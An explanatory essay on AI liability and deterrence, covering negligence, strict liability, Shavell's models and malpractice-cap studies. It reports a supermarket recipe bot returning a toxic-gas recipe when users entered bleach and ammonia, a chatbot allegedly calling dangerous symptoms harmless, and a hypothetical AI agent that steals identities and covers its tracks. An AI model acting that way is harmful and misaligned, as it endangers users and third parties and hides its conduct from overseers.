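# When does assigning blame for AI harms prevent them?

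## What does it mean to prevent AI harm by assigning blame?

Assigning blame means deciding, after a harm, who is responsible and to what extent. Courts do this by awarding damages, regulators by imposing penalties, and the public by withdrawing its trust and buying elsewhere. Much of the case for assigning blame is that a company that expects to be held responsible for harm its products cause has a reason to make them safer beforehand. Economists and lawyers call this effect deterrence and have studied it since the 1970s, with driving, pollution and medicines among the standard examples. AI systems add a complication because several organisations and people usually contribute to any one harmful output.

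In June 2023, the New Zealand supermarket chain PAK'nSAVE launched an online chatbot for using up leftovers. Shoppers typed in at least three ingredients and got a recipe back, as the chain explained in *Savey Meal-bot* (2023). When a Twitter user named Liam Hehir entered water, bleach and ammonia, the bot returned a recipe for an "aromatic water mix" that would produce a deadly gas, according to The Decoder's *GPT grocery bot generating poison recipes*. Other people then got the bot to produce recipes containing ant poison and, in one case, 500 grams of human flesh.

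OpenAI, whose GPT-3.5 wrote the recipes, was the developer, the organisation that builds and trains an AI model. PAK'nSAVE was the deployer, the organisation that puts a model into a product and offers it to people. Hehir was the user, the person who prompts an AI system or acts on what it produces. Each could have taken precautions. OpenAI could have made the model refuse such requests in every product that used it. Its own ChatGPT, running on the same GPT-3.5, already blocked this one and cited the danger of toxic gas. PAK'nSAVE could have tested the tool with hostile and silly ingredients before launch, or never offered a free text box. Once the recipes circulated, it replaced the box with a fixed list of ingredients that did not include ammonia. A user could have chosen not to enter bleach as an ingredient, or at least not to make the recipe.

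One firm sometimes plays two of these parts. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against OpenAI, a Florida man alleges that he asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin hours before a medical emergency, and that it called the symptom "not something dangerous". OpenAI both built that model and offered it to him. The chatbot itself plays no part in the legal sense. Air Canada once argued that its customer-service bot, which had misinformed a grieving passenger about discounted fares, was a separate legal entity. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts how a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

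### Why people assign blame, and how

One purpose of blame is to compensate victims for what they have lost. Another is justice. On this view, a person who has been wronged is entitled to a remedy from whoever committed the wrong, even if the remedy has no effect on anyone's future conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) contrasts this view with that of economists. For economists, the purpose is deterrence, and compensation only transfers money from one person to another. Society gains when precautions prevent injuries, according to the discussion of efficiency in Justia's *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability*.

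A system can serve one of these purposes without necessarily serving the others, and New Zealand's is the clearest example. The country adopted an accident compensation scheme, which pays from a common pool, as a substitute for lawsuits over injuries. A shopper poisoned by a chatbot's recipe could be compensated from the pool without anyone settling whether OpenAI or PAK'nSAVE was at fault. It is a separate, factual question whether the two companies would test their next chatbot more carefully if they feared a lawsuit. That is the question here, and compensation and fairness matter only where they bear on it.

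The threat comes in several forms. A court can order one party to pay another damages, usually to cover the victim's losses and occasionally more, as punishment. A regulator can impose a fine, which goes to the state, and can often do so for a broken safety rule even if nobody was hurt. The state can also bring criminal charges, and the risk of prison can deter people who have no money to lose. Professional bodies can suspend or expel doctors and lawyers, but this sanction applies only to people who hold a licence. OpenAI has no medical licence, and the Florida lawsuit accuses it of practising medicine without one, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

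Blame can damage a reputation without any official being involved. This is the only form of blame in The Decoder's account of the recipe bot, and the chain still changed its product. Public censure also has the fewest safeguards, because nobody has to prove anything. It can fall on the person closest to the machine, even if that person had little control, a pattern that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone".

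### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

The Decoder reported no injury from the Savey Meal-bot. If a shopper in a country with ordinary injury lawsuits had followed one of its recipes, breathed the gas and gone to hospital, whether anyone owed them money would depend on the liability rule.

Under negligence, a party is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused an injury. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) divides the claim into a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and an actual injury, so reckless conduct that hurts nobody does not qualify. The standard is objective, which means a developer cannot plead ignorance of a common safety technique. Following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry is lax, but developers are not required to have adopted cutting-edge research.

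The shopper's lawyer could point out that ChatGPT blocked the same request, so OpenAI evidently had some way of stopping it, and that PAK'nSAVE could have installed the fixed ingredient list at launch instead of afterwards. OpenAI would answer that the supermarket decided what its customers could type, and both companies would say that nobody could have foreseen a customer cooking with bleach. Both would also blame the shopper, whose carelessness might reduce the award or, in some places, defeat the claim.

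Strict liability is simpler because whoever caused the harm pays, however careful they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is blasting with dynamite. The blaster has a duty not to injure anyone, whereas a driver has only a duty not to injure anyone carelessly. If strict liability applied to recipe bots, PAK'nSAVE would have to pay even after months of diligent testing. The rule probably would not apply, because courts reserve it mostly for abnormally dangerous activities, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, observe that judges are slow to add to the list.

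In the standard economic model, strict liability makes companies no more careful than negligence does. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes x for what a company spends on care, p(x) for the chance of an accident given that spending, and h for the size of the harm. The best level of care for society, x\*, minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A strictly liable company bears both costs, so it chooses x\*. Under negligence, a company pays h only if it spends less than the courts' standard of care. If the courts set that standard at x\*, a company that spends less faces the full expected cost, at least x\* + p(x\*)h, instead of x\* alone. Spending more than x\* wouldn't reduce its liability any further, so it also chooses x\*.

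Negligence and strict liability differ in how much of the activity continues. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a poisoning caused by the recipe bot costs $1 million, and that its yearly chance is 2% with a free text box and 0.5% with a fixed ingredient list. The list costs $10,000 a year to maintain and cuts the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000 a year, so the supermarket chain installs it under either rule. Under negligence, the chain then pays $10,000 a year. Under strict liability, it pays an average of $15,000, because it also pays for poisonings the list doesn't prevent. If the bot earns $12,000 a year before these costs, the chain runs it under negligence and closes it under strict liability.

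Closing the bot is the right result if its total value to everyone is $12,000. But if shoppers also save $5,000 worth of food, and the chain earns nothing from those savings, the bot is worth $17,000. Its total cost is $15,000, so closing it would be a net loss of $2,000.

Negligence also requires a court to know more than strict liability does. Under strict liability, the judge needs to know how large the harm was and who caused it. Under negligence, the judge must also work out how much care was worth taking and how much the company took. The negligence standard leaves out any care the court cannot observe, such as how hard the engineers tried to break the bot, so the company has less reason to take it. Shavell counts this in favour of strict liability. Choi replies that strict liability draws out hidden knowledge only if developers have it. If they do not know how to prevent the harm at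 reasonable cost, the rule just works as a charge on releasing AI systems. Some critics would welcome that because they think the systems are not ready for release.

Product liability depends more on the product sold than on the conduct of the people who made it. The claimant has to show a defect, which Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, says is usually a bad design, an error in manufacture, or a missing or useless warning. A text box that accepts bleach looks like a design defect, and a page with no caution about cleaning products might have a warning defect. Manufacturing defects are harder to identify in software, though Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that inadequate training data counts as one. Lawyers often describe product liability as strict, but van der Merwe and colleagues call it a mixture,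 with some parts that look much like negligence.

Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product claim against Character Technologies, the maker of a companion chatbot, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The claim could rest only on defects in the app, not on the ideas or expressions in it. By that reasoning, the Savey Meal-bot's open text box could support a claim, but the wording of the recipe might not. The judge also accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component, which was roughly OpenAI's role in the supermarket's bot. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury ruled on either theory.

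### Rules before the harm

All of these rules apply after someone has been harmed. The alternative is to act beforehand, for example by requiring every recipe bot to meet a safety standard or requiring a company to get a licence before offering one. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two approaches on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the victim would sue, and what each system costs to run.

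For the supermarket bot, the first and last of these favour liability. PAK'nSAVE and OpenAI presumably knew far more about the tool than any food regulator did in 2023, and a liability system costs little when accidents are rare, because nobody has to do anything until one happens. The other two can favour regulation. A shopper with a burning throat may never connect it to a supermarket's website, or may not think a lawsuit worth the trouble, and some AI systems could do more damage than their makers could ever pay for. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally best.

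Lawsuits and regulation also depend on each other. Courts usually treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, but they usually do not treat compliance as a complete excuse. For the most capable AI models, van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to choose one, with lawsuits serving in its place until it arrives and supplementing it afterwards. Haykel describes a trade in which companies accept outside audits and disclose how they work in return for immunity from lawsuits. Legislatures have begun to write both liability rules and safety regulations for AI.

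### Precaution, defensive practice or withdrawal

If PAK'nSAVE's managers know before the launch that they might be blamed for a poisoning, the threat may lead them to take real precautions, meaning ones that make the harm less likely or less severe. They could use the fixed ingredient list, or spend a week trying to break the bot and then fix the problems they find.

Companies might instead turn to defensive practice, which lowers their chance of being blamed but does little to reduce the harm. For example, they might add a line to the terms of use telling shoppers to rely on their own judgement, or compile test reports that nobody acts on. Negligence law gives companies a particular reason to do this, because courts judge care by the evidence of it, and companies can benefit from that evidence even when it prevents no harm. Whether a measure is a precaution or defensive practice depends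 on its effect on harm, whatever the company's motive. A warning that shoppers read and heed is a precaution, and so is a test report that leads an engineer to fix something.

OpenAI responded to the Florida lawsuit by pointing to its terms of service, which rule out using ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, and to newer models that are better at recognising when someone needs a doctor, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. The terms protect only patients who know about them and follow them, while a better model can also protect patients who have never read them. How much the terms help the company depends on the courts. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check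 for themselves. Where judges give disclaimers so little weight, a company has to make the product safer or consider withdrawing it.

Withdrawal means dropping the system, wholly or in part. Even the ingredient list was a small withdrawal, since it excluded anyone whose leftovers were not on it. Schneier and Sanders expect liability to make some AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable, and they are content with that because they think nobody is obliged to accommodate systems that cannot be trusted. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, worry that courts' errors make lawsuits unpredictable, which keeps firms out of activities that would have done more good than harm. Which view is right depends on how much a given system is worth to people other than its owner, and on how often courts blame the wrong party.

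It can be hard to tell from outside why a company withdrew a product. In March 2025 PAK'nSAVE retired the Savey Meal-bot, after 144,000 visits and about 88,300 recipes, and its notice gives no reason. The chain may have feared another round of headlines, which would count as withdrawal under the threat of blame, or it may just have finished with an old promotion.

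## What must be true for the threat of blame to change behaviour?

A company has a financial reason to take a precaution when the precaution lowers its expected bill for harm by more than it costs. Shavell's model of care, which he credits to a 1973 paper by Brown, assumes that a strictly liable company pays every time it causes harm. In practice companies often escape, because a victim never sues or cannot prove what happened. Call the chance of having to pay q, and write L for the size of the loss (Shavell's h). The company then chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

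x + q·p(x)·L

while society does best when x + p(x)·L is as small as possible. At q = 1 the two sums are the same. At q = 0.3 the company counts each dollar of harm to others as 30 cents, and it spends too little on care.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI product has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million harm, and that a fix costing $40,000 a year would halve that chance. The fix cuts the expected annual harm from $200,000 to $100,000, a net gain to society of $60,000. A company that always pays for the harm buys the fix because it saves $100,000 in expected damages. If the company expects to pay only 30% of the time, the fix saves it just $30,000, so it doesn't buy. The company breaks even when q, the probability that it pays for the harm, is 0.4, because the expected saving then equals the $40,000 cost.

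A court that knew how often companies escape liability could make up for it with higher damages. Shavell's rule is to divide the loss by q. At q = 0.3, the company would owe $33.3 million each time it lost, and the fix would again save it $100,000. He recommends this for harms that are easy to hide, such as dumping toxic waste at night. For harms that everybody notices, the extra damages would make companies take too much care.

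A fine, a drop in sales or a suspended medical licence can affect a party's decision in the same way as damages, as long as the party sees it as a loss.

### Negligence and strict liability when blame is uncertain

The company in this example is strictly liable. Under negligence, buying the fix would end its liability if courts treat the fix as reasonable care. That makes a large difference when q is low.

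| Rule | Company's expected yearly cost without the fix | With the fix | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, q = 1 | $200,000 | $140,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, q = 0.3 | $60,000 | $70,000 | No |
| Negligence, q = 0.3 | $60,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, q = 0.3, company pays only for accidents the fix would have stopped | $30,000 | $40,000 | No |

In the third row, the fix prevents half of the accidents and also frees the company from paying for the rest, so the break-even q falls to 0.2. Shavell points out this sudden drop in liability at the standard of care, and infers that a negligence rule can still produce the right amount of care when damages are somewhat less than the harm.

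In the fourth row, the advantage disappears because the company can show that some accidents would have happened even with the fix, and it pays only for the rest. Shavell thinks courts often lack the information to tell which accidents those are. But Choi notes that an AI developer may well argue that extra safety measures could not have prevented the injury, and a developer usually knows more about its model than the person suing does.

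Besides missing the care they cannot observe, courts applying negligence leave some choices unexamined. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI companies similarly, checking whether they used well-established safety techniques but not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all. If the $40,000 fix were a decision to build a less autonomous product, a negligent company and a careful one might look the same in court. A strictly liable company would still take that decision into account.

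Negligence and strict liability also lead to different amounts of the activity, as with the supermarket that would run its recipe bot under negligence but close it under strict liability. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explains the difference using taxi fares. Under negligence, careful drivers do not pay for injuries they cause to pedestrians, so fares leave out that cost and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, drivers do pay, so fares rise by the expected cost of the injuries and demand falls.

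How much liability matters depends on whether the victims are also customers. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, diners who knew the risk at each restaurant would avoid the dirty ones, so restaurants would keep their kitchens clean even if nobody could sue them. Diners who know only the average risk cannot pick out the cleaner restaurants, so some form of liability is necessary. If diners misjudge even the average risk, negligence liability still keeps kitchens clean, but only strict liability leads them to buy the right number of meals. AI users probably belong in one of the last two groups, since few can compare how often rival models fail. Someone who receives a phishing email from another person's AI agent is worse off still, because they were never a customer and cannot take their business elsewhere. This is why Weil thinks liability matters most for harm to third parties.

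Even if this favours strict liability for AI, courts usually impose it only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Requiring an activity to be uncommon would exclude most chatbots, however risky they turned out to be, because so many people use them. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that this requirement is a mistake.

### When the victim can also take care

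In many accidents the victim could also have taken care, but a rule that compensates every victim in full gives them no financial reason to do so. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, which frees the injurer from liability if the victim was careless. Many courts instead use comparative negligence, which splits the loss when both sides were careless. In Shavell's model, each of these rules leads both sides to take the right amount of care, but the model makes the demanding assumption that courts set the standards of care correctly.

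No such rule can also get both sides to do the right amount of their activity. Drivers will drive the right number of miles only if they bear the full cost of accidents, and pedestrians will walk the right number only if they do too, but they cannot both bear the full cost. Shavell therefore prefers strict liability, with the contributory negligence defence, where reducing the injurer's activity matters more, and negligence where reducing the victim's matters more.

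### Hand's formula and the AI developer

The best-known statement of reasonable care came from a case about a victim's carelessness. In January 1944, a tug's crew in New York Harbor threw off a line between two rows of barges. One row broke loose, and a tanker's propeller tore a hole in a barge called the Anna C, which sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

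Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the bargee's absence counted against the barge's owner. He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident, P, the gravity of the injury, L, and the burden of adequate precautions, B. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P·L

Hand thought it fair to require a bargee to be on board during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. The barge's owner recovered the full cost of the collision but only two thirds of the cost of the sinking.

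In the example, B is the $40,000 cost of the fix. It should be compared with the harm the fix would prevent, $100,000 a year, so a company that skips the fix is negligent. If B were compared with the whole expected harm, $200,000, a company would wrongly count as negligent for refusing to spend $150,000 on the same fix, even though that would cost more than the harm it prevented.

Hand put no numbers on his three terms. He could rely on what everyone in the harbour knew about moorings, short winter days and hurried tug crews. AI developers have less shared knowledge to rely on. According to Choi, software engineers have tried for years to define reasonable development practice and remain divided, with little evidence that any one approach is safer. He finds the same problem in the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US government's standards institute, NIST. It leaves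 the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges that experts do not agree on how to measure the risks reliably. Without such measurements, nobody can say how much a precaution lowers P.

Corporate Compliance Insights expects courts to assemble a standard from industry practice, companies' internal policies, voluntary frameworks, expert witnesses and hindsight. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests looking at the system's design, including how brittle its safeguards are and whether a human oversees it. A court can observe those things, but it still has to decide how robust a safeguard should have been. Courts could also use the safety policies that the largest developers publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance, on the ground that people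 may expect similar assurance from AI companies. As of June 2026, the lawyers and judges working on the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* were still discussing a draft.

Choi suggests judging AI developers by the customs of their profession, as courts judge doctors. A developer who followed one recognised school of practice would not be negligent just because another school disagreed. This standard is easier to apply than Hand's formula, but it gives developers less reason to improve on a custom that is too lax. Choi argues that the standard would at least make experts testify about what the custom is, and would still catch obviously unacceptable practices.

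AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that judges without technical expertise could steer AI development in ways nobody intended. Weil treats the same lack of expertise as a reason for strict liability. His argument is stronger on this point, because a judge who cannot estimate the probability of harm and the burden of preventing it can often still establish that someone was hurt.

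### Five conditions

The threat of blame gives a party reason to take a precaution only if that party:

- can affect the risk;
- knows how to reduce it, or can find out at a reasonable cost;
- expects someone to hold it responsible;
- can pay;
- bears the cost itself.

**The blamed party must be able to affect the risk.** If nothing a party does changes the risk p, making it pay only moves money, unless it responds by doing less of the activity. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, observe that users of AI agents may be unable to spot a defect, or to change how the agent works if they do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which the person who approves an AI system's last step is exposed to liability but the designer of the faulty memory component is not.

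A company must **know how** to prevent a harm, but a strong enough threat may lead it to search for a fix it doesn't yet know. Suppose a $20,000 test has an even chance of revealing the fix in the example. Under full liability, the fix saves the company $60,000 more than it costs, so the test is worth $30,000 on average and the company runs it. At q = 0.3, a strictly liable company wouldn't buy the fix even if it knew about it, so it has no reason to run the test.

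Testing can also increase a company's liability, because the company can no longer call a risk unforeseeable once it has discovered it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers but thinks fear of lawsuits will discourage them from investigating and disclosing new risks. The summary in The ALI Adviser calls this effect "actively perverse", since society relies largely on the developers to discover those risks. He proposes that government or neutral experts investigate them instead.

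**Expecting to be held responsible.** The threat of blame depends on the company's own estimate, before any harm, of q, the chance that it will be held responsible. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that managers tend to avoid thinking about extreme risks. If so, even a penalty that was certain to follow would do little. When q is low for more ordinary harms, the main reasons are problems of proof, vague standards and delay.

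A victim can fail to prove causation even when everyone agrees the company was careless. The victim normally has to show that the carelessness more likely than not caused the injury. The fix in the example would have prevented half of the accidents. If nothing distinguishes those accidents from the others, each victim can show only a 50% chance that the fix would have helped, which is not enough. The company could skip the fix and win every case. Shavell discusses an alternative, making the company pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. It would then owe $5 million per accident, or $100,000 a year on average, and would buy the fix.

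AI makes the evidence harder to get. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would make the largest developers strictly liable for catastrophes, partly because their own labs hold the records of their design and training choices. Weil describes an AI agent that is told to start a profitable online business, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. Under negligence law, the victims would have to name a specific precaution that would have stopped it, and they may not be able to prove that any would have. A Rhode Island bill he helped design would make the developer pay if the agent's conduct would be wrongful in a human and neither the user nor any company that modified the model could have foreseen it. Ramakrishnan would keep the negligence standard but let such a victim reach a jury without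 further evidence of carelessness.

A vague standard can make companies more careful. Shavell finds that if courts make small errors in judging care, companies will tend to do more than the standard requires, to be on the safe side. But if the errors are so large that verdicts are unrelated to care, negligence becomes strict liability with a low q. For example, if courts blamed the company in 30% of accidents whether or not it had bought the fix, its costs would be those in the second row of the table, and it would not buy the fix.

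Delay also weakens the threat of blame. To a company that discounts future money at 10% a year, a $100,000 saving ten years away is worth about $39,000 today, slightly less than the fix costs. Courts can offset this by adding interest, but it is harder to correct for managers who will have left by then, or for jurors who must judge an old decision after AI methods have changed.

The threat of blame is weaker when a company can't pay for the full harm. A company with $3 million in assets cannot lose $10 million, so at q = 1 it treats a $10 million harm roughly as it would at q = 0.3 with unlimited assets.

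**Bearing the cost.** Insurance moves the cost to someone else but need not remove the incentive to take precautions. An insurer that covers the whole loss and can see whether the company has the fix will charge about $200,000 without it and $100,000 with it, so the company buys the fix. If the insurer cannot tell, the premium is the same either way and the fix saves the company nothing. Shavell expects insurers in that position to sell only partial cover. A company left with half the loss would save $50,000 by buying the fix, which is enough to justify it, but one left with 30% would save only $30,000, which is not. AI insurers therefore need some way to check their customers' precautions, and so face the measurement problem that Choi found in the NIST framework.

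Contracts can also move the cost of harm. Hyperdimensional notes that software companies have long sold their products "as-is" and disclaimed liability in terms that customers cannot negotiate. The Future of Life Institute accuses AI developers of passing liability to smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the underlying model, and its bill would void contracts that make others reimburse a developer for a catastrophe. Such contracts would do less damage if the smaller firm could judge the model's risk, because it would then insist on a lower price for a riskier model and the developer would pay for the danger through lost revenue. A firm that cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one has no basis for demanding that lower price.

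## Have lawsuits made doctors and drivers more careful?

The five conditions come from theory, and they are hard to test because nobody can count the accidents that the fear of a lawsuit prevented. Researchers instead look for places where a government weakened or strengthened the threat of lawsuits, and check whether injuries then rose or fell. American states have changed that threat for doctors and drivers many times since the 1970s, and their hospital and road-death records go back that far. Nobody has comparable data for AI companies. Doctors and drivers are an imperfect substitute, since most of them carry insurance that pays the damages.

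### Malpractice law and patient safety

Patients who sue doctors usually claim negligence, and courts judge the doctor's care by the standards of the profession. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that patients have sued 31% of American doctors at some point, and that over 70% of those claims ended without a payment. Malpractice insurance became scarce or expensive in the mid-1970s, the mid-1980s and the early 2000s. Each time, medical societies pressed their states to make claims harder to win or worth less.

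Researchers have studied caps on non-economic damages more than any other reform. These caps limit compensation for pain and suffering, but not for medical bills or lost wages. In 2014, California's cap was $250,000. If the fear of damages keeps doctors careful, a cap should make them less careful, and more patients should get hurt.

Researchers usually check this with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a state that adopted a cap with the change over the same years in states that did not. Suppose surgical infections rose from 10 to 13 per thousand patients in the capped state and from 10 to 12 elsewhere. Researchers would attribute the extra one per thousand to the cap. That estimate would be wrong if something else affected infections in the capped state's hospitals at about the same time.

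Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, searched for every study published between 1990 and November 2019 that compared doctors' liability risk with the quality of care. They found 37, and most reported no link. Of the 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. Results for childbirth were more evenly split, with nine studies finding no link and seven finding limited evidence that liability affected outcomes such as birth injuries. The studies differed too much to combine into a single estimate, so the review counts their results, which gives a small, imprecise study as much weight as a large one.

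In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial in the same issue of the journal JAMA, Sage and Underhill accept the overall finding but argue that the review may understate the effect of liability. Some of the 37 studies looked at small changes in state law that many doctors probably never heard about, and pooling these with studies of claims and premiums may have pulled the overall result towards zero.

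Their other reason is that carelessness can itself raise the measured liability risk. In 21 of the studies, the measure included the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance, all of which careless doctors push up. If lawsuits make doctors more careful, but careless doctors also attract more lawsuits, the two effects can cancel out and leave no visible link. Studies of changes in the law mostly avoid this problem, because one hospital's mistakes do not cause a state to adopt a cap.

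Courtemanche and Garuccio's review is the most recent and concentrates on changes in the law. They first check whether caps weaken the legal threat to doctors. Among the stronger studies of caps and of malpractice reform in general, ten findings show lower risk for doctors, three show no change and none shows an increase. The studies of patients mostly find no harm, and Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps have generally not made patients worse off. Caps did not raise deaths from coronary heart disease or deaths after a hospital stay, though one study found more deaths from medical and surgical complications. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members stand to gain from caps, funded Courtemanche and Garuccio's work, and they say the views are their own.

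They also warn against reading too much into a null result, which can mean that a cap had no effect or that the data were too noisy to show one. Caps also tend to attract doctors to a state, and patients who can see a doctor sooner may do better. The injury rate could therefore stay the same even if each doctor became slightly less careful.

Military hospitals are a more extreme test, because doctors there are immune from malpractice suits by active-duty patients. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that Frakes and Gruber (2020) compared births with and without this immunity and found no evidence that it affected outcomes. This is hard to explain if lawsuits are the main reason obstetricians are careful. The finding is weaker evidence about civilian doctors, who have no military superiors to answer to.

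Limiting joint and several liability seems to have made childbirth safer. This rule lets a patient collect the whole award from any one responsible party, and many states have limited it. Six results in the review show better birth outcomes after such limits, three show no change and none shows harm. A likely explanation is that patients could no longer collect a careless doctor's share from the hospital and had to seek it from the doctor. If so, a law meant to reduce liability raised it for the doctors delivering babies, who then took more care.

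### Two studies of caps with different answers

The best evidence that malpractice liability protects patients comes from *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022). It covers Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all adopted caps on malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. The study measured safety by using a US health agency's list of preventable hospital injuries, such as an instrument left inside a patient. An earlier draft compared the five states with 26 that had no new cap and found that most kinds of injury became 10% to 15% more common, according to Engstrom's 2015 review in the online legal journal Jotwell. Deaths did not increase. The published version reports increases in certain non-fatal injuries.

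Injuries rose gradually, which is consistent with hospitals slowly relaxing their standards. Black told the trade publication Relias Media that hospitals may also invest less in safety once a cap is in place. Some earlier researchers may have missed the rise because it was gradual and many looked only at the first years after a reform. Many also counted only deaths.

The study has several weaknesses. Its injury counts come from billing records, which miss many injuries. Black concedes that doctors may take on riskier procedures after a cap, which would raise the number of injuries even if no one became less careful. The decline was also broad, covering bloodstream infections from intravenous lines, which rarely lead to lawsuits, as well as forgotten instruments, which often do. Black and Zabinski see this as a general relaxation of care. It could equally mean that something besides the caps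 was going wrong in hospitals in those five states, a possibility they acknowledge.

By contrast, Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found no noticeable change in several measures of health care quality after states adopted caps. They used a national survey of hospital discharges from 1979 to 2005, which let them include the many states that adopted caps in the 1980s. They measured deaths from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes, hospital stays that good outpatient care would have avoided, and injuries and complications in childbirth. They also used patients' own reports of cancer screening, which are relevant because missed cancers are a common reason for suing.

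Frakes and Jena then looked at a different legal change, the switch from local to national standards of care. States used to judge a doctor against the customary practice of doctors in the same locality. From the 1960s, most of them switched to a national standard, about 14 of them during the study period. The switch raised the standard that courts expected where local care was worse than the national average, and lowered it where local care was better.

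| Measure (an increase means worse care) | After a cap | Largest increase after a cap that the data leave plausible | After the law raised the standard | After the law lowered the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths, selected conditions | +0.8% | +6.6% | −7.6% | +5.2% |
| Avoidable hospital stays | +0.3% | +4.9% | −47.4% | −1.4% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −2.2% | +5.7% | −12.6% | −4.3% |
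| Preventable delivery complications | −1.2% | +6.9% | −40.3% | +11% |

The improvements after the standard rose are surprisingly large, but their exact size is uncertain. The figure reported for avoidable hospital stays is on a logarithmic scale, and converts to about 38% as an ordinary percentage. The estimate falls by roughly half when Frakes and Jena allow each state its own long-term trend. Each result also rests on only some of the 14 or so states, since some began above the national average and others below.

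Frakes and Jena found no sign that the gap was already closing in the years before each switch, which makes it less likely that the states with the worst care were improving anyway. They had less reason to believe that lower standards caused the rise in hospital deaths, because most of that rise came before the law changed.

The two studies disagree about caps less than they seem to. Frakes and Jena left out injuries during surgery because a cap may change which patients have surgery. Zabinski and Black's list includes many such injuries. The studies also cover different generations of caps. Both could be right if caps worsen some aspects of hospital safety without affecting deaths or births. But the upper limits in the table are all below 7%, so Frakes and Jena's data are hard to reconcile with a 10% to 15% increase in the outcomes they measured.

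### Why a new standard did more than a cap

The model that Frakes and Jena use helps explain the contrast between caps and standards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors rate the severity of an illness from 0 to 1, and that a $100 precaution is worth $1,000 times the rating. Doctors should then take the precaution for every patient rated above 0.1. But suppose they think it is worth only half its true value, so they take it only for patients rated above 0.2.

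For a patient rated 0.15, the precaution is worth $150, but the doctor values it at $75 and skips it. If courts judge doctors by custom, this is not negligent, because every other doctor would skip it too. The doctor owes no damages, so capping them has no effect. If the law instead requires the precaution for everyone above 0.1, a doctor who skips it owes $150. That is much more than the $25 the doctor thought the precaution would waste, so a doctor who expects to pay will take it.

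Under a customary standard, the size of an award matters mainly when doctors are unsure what a court will decide. A doctor who fears that a judge will misunderstand local custom may do a little extra to be safe, and a cap on awards weakens that motive. Frakes and Jena therefore expected caps to have small effects at most.

A cap also changes a payment that doctors rarely make. Engstrom reports that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six sound claims gets nothing, so the chance of paying for a negligent injury (q in the previous section) is about 1.7%. The expected payment is therefore about 1.7 cents per dollar of harm, and a cap that cut awards by a quarter would lower it to about 1.3 cents. An insurer would usually pay that, and in most cases the doctor's premium does not depend on their own record. A lawsuit still takes up a doctor's time, causes stress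 and may damage their reputation, but a cap reduces these effects only if it discourages patients from suing.

The same low odds make it hard to attribute the improvement under higher standards to fear of damages. In the example, a doctor with a 1.7% chance of paying faces expected damages of only $2.50 for skipping the precaution, much less than the $25 the precaution seems to waste. Across all patients, this fear would lower the doctor's cutoff only from 0.2 to about 0.19. So either doctors worried about lawsuits far more than the odds justified, or the new standards produced the results in the table in some other way.

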